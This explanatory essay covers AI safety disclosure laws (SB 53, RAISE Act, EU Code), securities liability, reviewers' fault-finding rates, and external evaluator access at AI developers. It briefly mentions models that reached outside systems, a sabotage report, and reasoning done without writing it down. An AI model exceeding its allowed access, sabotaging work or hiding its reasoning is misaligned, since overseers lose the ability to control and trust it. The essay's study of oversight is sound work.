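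It would be unfair to expect all this in a prospectus, which would grow to thousands of pages, and Anthropic publishes some of it in its risk reports. But the prospectus could easily have been more exact in places. The September draft called safety work "resource-intensive" without giving a figure, although Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic had said elsewhere that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

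### Which model do the AI laws follow?

American states that require AI developers to write about safety have mostly modeled their laws on the prospectus rather than the safety case.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations, using outside assessors and managing the risks of models it uses internally. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

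The company must follow its own framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A false statement does not violate the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. As in securities law, liability then depends on how the company behaved, so a company can meet the legal standard and still be wrong about its model.

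SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the law sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, and it lets developers define their own thresholds. A framework might say, "We identify dangerous capabilities through expert judgement and review our thresholds regularly." That arguably meets the requirement to describe an approach, but it's hard to imagine a model that would breach that wording.

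The duty to follow the framework lets the state enforce a precise promise, which makes the promise much more valuable to the public but also riskier for the developer. A developer can break a promise to stop using a model if reviewers miss more than 2% of planted weaknesses, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider further mitigations". So the developer has the same reason to be vague as the company that sells shares.

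New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally went further. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition sets a goal, like those that Lord Cullen wanted for oil platforms, and developers would have needed something like a safety case to show that they had met it. In negotiations with the governor, legislators replaced most of the text, including the prohibition, with duties modelled on California's. The final law does give developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 is a similar law.

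The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice comes much closer to a safety case. Developers sign the Code voluntarily, as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, they normally define measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, and decide which tiers are acceptable. Before releasing a model they write a report for the European Commission's AI Office, and under the heading "reasons for proceeding" it must contain:

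- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company made the decision, including any influence from outsiders

The second item requires a developer to state in advance the conditions that would defeat its argument, and to update the report if one of them occurs. A developer might write that its justification fails if someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguards in more than 5% of attempts. Anyone who found such a method could then hold the developer to that statement. It could instead write that the justification fails "if the risk landscape changes significantly", which would be nearly worthless.

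| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | A public framework, and a public report on each new model | Much the same as in California | A framework and a report on each model, both for the AI Office |
| What the developer writes about a release | Summaries and results of its risk assessments | Much the same as in California | A justification, its safety margins and the conditions that would undo it |
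| Who decides how much risk is too much | The developer | The developer | The developer, with reasons |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The AI Office sees more than the public does, because developers only have to publish summaries of the EU documents, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. It has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, but it may find them hard to apply. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) points out that the Code leaves developers to decide what counts as an adequate justification, and argues that they present some value judgements as technical methods. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could do the task but was unwilling to.

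She considers this choice defensible because it errs on the side of assuming danger, but it can change a result substantially. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its score is 80% if refusals count as successes, 60% if they are left out, and 30% if they count as failures. A threshold of 50% means little until the developer has written down which score it uses.

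Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such choices. Each developer would explain its choice at every point but remain free to choose as it liked. This would make companies easier to compare and missing explanations easier to notice. Companies could still explain themselves in general terms, so the AI Office should probably also ask for the resulting number wherever there is one.

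California also has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, expects this to be one of the choices that shape the state's approach for years. It describes the law as a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. That verification depends on how detailed the frameworks are, because officials can't verify that a company takes an "appropriate" approach, however much access they have. After finishing their work on the study, one of its contributors joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

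The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee discussed safety evidence before release in its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. A weakness of disclosure laws is that courts usually examine a statement only after someone has lost money or been hurt. Evidence that arrives before release can prevent the harm, provided the developer has stated which results would count against the model.

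### What disclosure duties can achieve

One advantage that disclosure duties still have over a safety case in a company's private files is that they can make the company liable for false statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable to investors for a material false statement in its registration statement even if it made an honest mistake. The law is more lenient about opinions, but in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. The Court's example was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. This rule is the closest securities law comes to requiring a warrant, and a developer might break it by telling investors it believes its safeguards are effective without having tested them.

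A company also takes a legal risk if it describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because its warnings about security failures did not mention a flaw the company had already found in its social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Cases like this give Anthropic's lawyers a good reason to mention the four models that reached outside systems, whether or not the company would have published the details otherwise.

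Published documents also let readers compare developers. If three developers publish thresholds for the same hazard and one is ten times as high as the others, journalists and competitors can ask why. Readers can also compare a company's framework with its earlier versions. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that drops a risk, as OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, must publish the change and justify it. Ziosi sees producing such evidence as the law's main purpose, because legislators may act too late if they wait for certainty and may entrench bad rules if they act now.

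Liability is less effective at preventing the largest harms. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that perhaps not even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. If one of its models did $1 trillion of damage, that would cover about 13%, and Anthropic's shares would probably not be worth much by then. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company no reason to prevent an outcome that nobody survives, and too little reason to prevent other catastrophes.

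Legislators could make disclosure more useful without deciding how safe a model has to be. Item 305 requires a company to work out how much it could lose when interest rates rise, but doesn't limit that loss. A similar rule for AI could require developers to state, for each serious hazard, what they measured, the limit they had set beforehand and the result. A developer could still choose a bad limit or say it had no way to measure the hazard, but either answer would be definite enough for someone to challenge.

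## How well can reviewers find the faults?

A claim can be specific enough to refute and still go unchallenged for years because reviewers miss its faults. The few researchers who have studied this found that even careful reviewers overlook many faults. Extra detail seems to help mainly when it lets reviewers settle a question that would otherwise be a matter of opinion.

### Reviewing in stages

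Tim Kelly, the York engineer who described the seven traps, also divided the review of a safety case into four stages. The GSN standard now uses them, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*. A reviewer of the hospital's safety case might go through them like this:

1. Understand the argument. The reviewer tries to say in a few sentences what the hospital claims about wrong doses and why. If that takes a week of searching through appendices, the hospital should rewrite the document.
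2. Check its form. Every claim should lead to evidence or carry a mark saying that it is unfinished, and no claim should support itself in a loop.
3. Check that it says enough. The reviewer looks for missing details, such as which doctors do the checking and why a signature should mean that someone compared the doses.
4. Try to defeat it. The reviewer asks whether the warrants hold, then opens the evidence to see whether it says what the hospital claims.

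This order saves work because reviewers don't have to read test reports for an argument that makes no sense. But the early stages can use up all their time. Kelly calls the search for a buried argument "industrial archaeology", and Yu and colleagues warn that this search may lead reviewers to judge the presentation instead of the argument.

Authors can make the last stage much quicker. The *GSN Community Standard* (2021), from SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, recommends that the claim directly above a piece of evidence state only what that evidence shows, and that the reference point to the exact section. The hospital would then write "Every summary sent in March carries a signature" above its mail log. A reviewer could confirm that in minutes, and the hospital would have to state separately the doubtful inference that a signed summary has been checked.

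### Two reviewers and three real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tried this kind of criticism on published safety cases. Two of them separately read three cases and marked every step of reasoning that looked fallacious, then met and agreed on a final list. The reviewers were not experts on the systems, so they judged only the arguments.

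| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Running Europe's air traffic control as one system | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of prose | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first case, the reviewers agreed on only 4 of the 29 fallacies. This understates their agreement somewhat, because reviewer A stopped marking one recurring bad inference after the first few times. But the four shared fallacies were all of one type, evidence that does not support its claim. The reviewers agreed on none of the 13 fallacies of other types, and they marked different wording as ambiguous.

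A typical fallacy concerned the claim that there was enough direct evidence to show that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Three of the four premises were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which has no bearing on whether the design was any good.

The overlap between two reviewers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both missed. If the reviewers search independently and all faults are equally easy to find, the share of B's faults that A also found estimates the share of all faults that A found. In the air traffic control case, A found 4 of B's 8, or half, so A's 10 fallacies would be half of a total of about 20. The pair found 14, which leaves about 6 missed. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Any organisation with two reviewers could make this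 estimate if it kept their lists separate until both had finished.

The comparison can't show that detail prevents fallacies, even though the longest text had the fewest and the shortest had seven per page. Both aviation cases were preliminary, and the reviewers read only the diagrams, not the accompanying prose. Faults may also be harder to find in long prose than in a diagram. A fairer test would plant the same faults in a vague and a detailed version of the same safety case, then give each version to different reviewers.

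A reviewer can also judge the same argument differently the second time. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale, and later rated the same arguments again. A student's two ratings typically differed by between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the kind of argument. Professionals might be more consistent, but one point could easily be the difference between accepting an argument and rejecting it.

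*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed how two safety experts rated 171 defeaters, or objections, that a language model wrote for two safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's particle collider. The experts scored each defeater on what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay, and why it mattered. In both cases they agreed most about where the flaw lay (kappa 0.44 and 0.33) and least about why it mattered (−0.02 and 0.15). For the cruise control, they gave the same "why" score to 56% of the defeaters, which is about what chance would produce.

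Where a defeater applies is close to a factual question, since it either points to a particular claim or doesn't. The written rubric in Fox and colleagues' study of AI scribes probably raised agreement for the same reason. It is less clear that a stricter notation would help. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that translating arguments into formal logic would improve them enough to be worthwhile, and points out that fewer people might then be able to read them. For example, a doctor who could object to the claim "a doctor who signs has checked every dose" might not be able to if it were written in symbols.

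### Can a calculation settle it?

One appealing response to this much disagreement among reviewers is to calculate the level of confidence. An assessor rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a score for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, examined twelve such techniques and tried to make each one produce an absurd result while keeping as close as possible to its inventors' own example and settings. They succeeded with nine, and had no suitable example to start from for the other three.

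One counterexample uses a technique by Ayoub and colleagues, which scores each piece of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and the assessor's uncertainty. The three scores add up to 1. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. The evidence for each of the first 20 had a sufficiency of 0.8, and the claim that all the hazards were under control came out at 0.801.

They then supposed that the evidence for hazard 20 was very weak, with a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.9. An engineer would stop and investigate, but the overall score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. Next they merged hazards 1 to 19 into a single entry, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped to 0.079, which made the argument unacceptable.

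A plain average has the same weakness and is easier to follow. Nineteen hazards at 0.8 and one at 0.05 average 0.76. If the hospital merges the nineteen into one hazard at 0.8, the average falls to 0.43. An author could therefore raise the score by splitting a well-controlled hazard into many small ones, which would look like thoroughness. The hospital could avoid this by reporting the lowest score, which is 0.05 both before and after the merger. But that score would only direct readers to hazard 20, which they could find in the hazard log without any arithmetic.

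Two other counterexamples show how little some scores depend on the substance:

- One technique rates a hazard log partly by asking whether there is information on the competence of the people involved. A long record of incompetence is information, so two hopeless engineers who check each other's work could earn a very high rating.
- In another, an assessor who was 99.9% confident that the list of hazards was complete got a final confidence of 90.0%. An assessor who was only 0.1% confident got 86.4%.

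These examples show that the techniques can fail, but they don't show that the techniques usually do. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still beat unaided judgement, but they want its inventors to show this with experiments or historical records. They also point out that few of the inventors say what score is high enough to put a system into service. Without that threshold, a reviewer can't tell whether a result of 80% is a reason to approve the system or to reject it.

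*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also finds numbers hard to justify, here for an argument that a model is too weak to help much with cyberattacks. It adds that trying to produce the numbers can improve the safety case. It also proposes estimating confidence in the lowest-level claims with the Delphi method, in which several experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and estimate again. Language models would play all the experts, so that other people could repeat the exercise and see how it reached its result.

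Repeatability is an advantage, but it doesn't make an estimate accurate. Graydon and Holloway observe that a technique that always reported "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. Several copies of one model may also agree because they share a mistake. The paper's proposal for deciding which defeaters to investigate first looks more useful, because reviewers seldom have time for all of them. The paper also proposes ways to present confidence to the executives who decide on a release. The two or three doubts that could change the decision would probably help them more than a single percentage.

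### Language models as reviewers

Several groups have tried language models as reviewers because they can quickly read a whole safety case, including its appendices. Yu and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old) produce 960 reviews of four safety cases, using Kelly's stages. The researchers graded the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which doesn't measure how many faults the models found.

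The reviews reported some real faults and some that didn't exist. In the safety case for a drug infusion pump, two claims had the label G3. One said that the pump's designers had dealt with overinfusion, but nothing supported it, as DeepSeek-R1 noticed. Gemini 2.0 Flash objected to both claims, although the other had supporting evidence. The models also complained about documents that the safety case cited but that they hadn't been given. Yu and colleagues count these complaints as errors, though a human outsider without the documents could hardly do better.

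Hit rates are available from experiments on other kinds of material, in which researchers planted the faults themselves:

- *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) used small arguments of three to ten statements. The model found nearly all the defects, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct arguments. In some of these it treated an exception that blocks a conclusion as support for it. A reviewer of a safety case who made that mistake would count a defeater as evidence.
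- *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested claims from research papers. Two versions of an AI judge found 61.8% and 57.7% of 553 faults, with no false alarms on 19 sound claims. By the rule of three, 19 is few enough that the rate of false alarms could still be about 15%.
- *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual mistakes in engineering calculations, such as a misstated rule that left every digit unchanged. Four AI judges each marked at most about a third of them as errors.
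- *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer found 11 of 27 defects in medical manuscripts. It did worst on matters of style and on faults in the computer code, which a reader of the prose largely can't see.
- *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) let a model send queries to 24 flawed prediction tools, three times each. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs, and all three misses concerned the smallest flaw of its type.

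The tasks and models differ too much for a ranking. But the last reviewer could question the system itself, while the one with the medical manuscripts was looking for some faults that the text didn't show. This fits the point that reviewers can't find a fault in what they never see.

Ordinary software found every planted fault in the experiments on research claims, manuscripts and prediction tools, but it had been built to find those kinds of fault. In the *EngTrace* experiment, the automatic checks caught none of the conceptual mistakes. It would be sensible to have software check for loops, empty fields and arithmetic errors, and to have language models look for weaknesses that nobody can define in advance, with a person judging what the models find. The model's results on conceptual mistakes suggest that the person should also read the warrants.

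A model may also accept claims without checking them. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), language models audited computer code accompanied by misleading notes from an analysis tool. Three configurations of DeepSeek's models checked about three quarters of the notes that falsely reported a danger, but only about half of those that falsely reported safety. This weakness matters for safety cases, which consist mostly of assurances, though another model, qwen-plus, didn't have it. Assurances may be harder to refute, since the reviewer has to show that something is missing, but the instructions also matter. When explicitly asked to check the notes, one of the DeepSeek models refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

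False alarms become a burden in a long document. Suppose a safety case has 500 steps, of which 10 are faulty, and a model finds 60% of the faults but also flags 10% of the sound steps. It will flag 55 steps, only 6 of them faulty. A person can check 55 steps far faster than 500, so the model is useful for a first pass. Treating the other 445 steps as approved would be a mistake, because 4 of them are faulty.

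The same kind of trial could test human reviewers. A regulator could plant twenty faults in a copy of a real safety case and send it to the firms that want to review such documents. Some of the faults should be ones that earlier reviewers missed, as with the hospital's planted errors.

### What an outside reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who has only the document can't finish the last stage. To find out whether the evidence says what the developer claims, an outsider needs at least:

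- the raw results, because a summary can hide a scoring rule that counts a wrong correction as a success
- the version that the developer tested, or proof that the version in use is the same
- the evidence that the developer rejected or left out, such as nine failed trials before the one in the report
- staff who can answer questions in private, since they know which results people argued about

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. METR also wants evaluators to be able to tell the public what they could not see.

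In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. According to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

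Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic said that it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, and that METR could publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covered.

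This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier with the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Permission to publish matters because, if a company can block an unfavourable review, the public can learn almost nothing from the absence of bad reviews. A redaction does less damage when the reader knows where it is and the reviewer can say whether it affects the conclusion, as METR did for Anthropic's earlier sabotage report, but it still prevents anyone else from repeating the reasoning. One person with experience of such disputes told Reuters that what a company regards as a trade secret may also be what a reviewer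 needs to judge the risk. The ban on architecture could be an example, because a model's design may affect how much reasoning it can do without writing it down.

The four assessors OpenAI signed agreements with in November will not get employee-level access, and OpenAI's staff may hesitate to talk to them. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but the story is a good reason to keep interviews private, as METR has requested.

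Independence also depends on who pays. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A favourable report is weaker evidence when the evaluator has a large contract at stake, though the evaluator may still be honest.

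No rule yet requires the companies to keep these arrangements generous. In late September, executives of six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the steps are voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Companies and evaluators also told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend, so even an evaluator with full access may have only weak tests to run. California's auditor registry and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning could help by asking evaluators what share of planted faults they find, so that a list of qualified auditors would also show how well they find problems.

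### Do long safety cases exhaust their reviewers?

Detail makes a safety case longer, which can make its faults harder to find. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. If those documents average 30 pages and a reviewer spends two minutes on each page, reading everything once takes more than ten weeks of full-time work. A tired reviewer in the eighth week will probably miss things that a fresh one would catch. Greenwell and colleagues include "verbose argument" in their list of 33 fallacies because irrelevant material can distract readers from a weak claim.

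The usual reply is that authors can arrange the detail in layers. The hospital could put its main claims, their warrants and the largest remaining risks on two pages, followed by the entries for each hazard, then the trial reports and raw counts. The medical director would read the two pages, while an outside reviewer could follow any claim down to the data. SCSC's advice supports this. SCSC recommends citing exact sections but warns against citing hundreds of individual tests where one reference to the test results would do.

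Layers work only if the summary accurately reflects the detail beneath it, and a reviewer can test that by sampling. If the reviewer picks 59 references at random from the whole safety case and every one supports its claim, the reviewer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all the references don't support their claims. At half an hour per reference, this takes about 30 hours instead of ten weeks.

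Sampling detects general carelessness well but can easily miss a single serious mistake. If only 4 of 400 references are bad, a sample of 59 will miss all four about half the time, and one of them may concern a hazard that could kill someone. The reviewer should therefore read everything beneath the few most dangerous hazards and sample the rest. This requires the top layer of the safety case to make clear which hazards those are.
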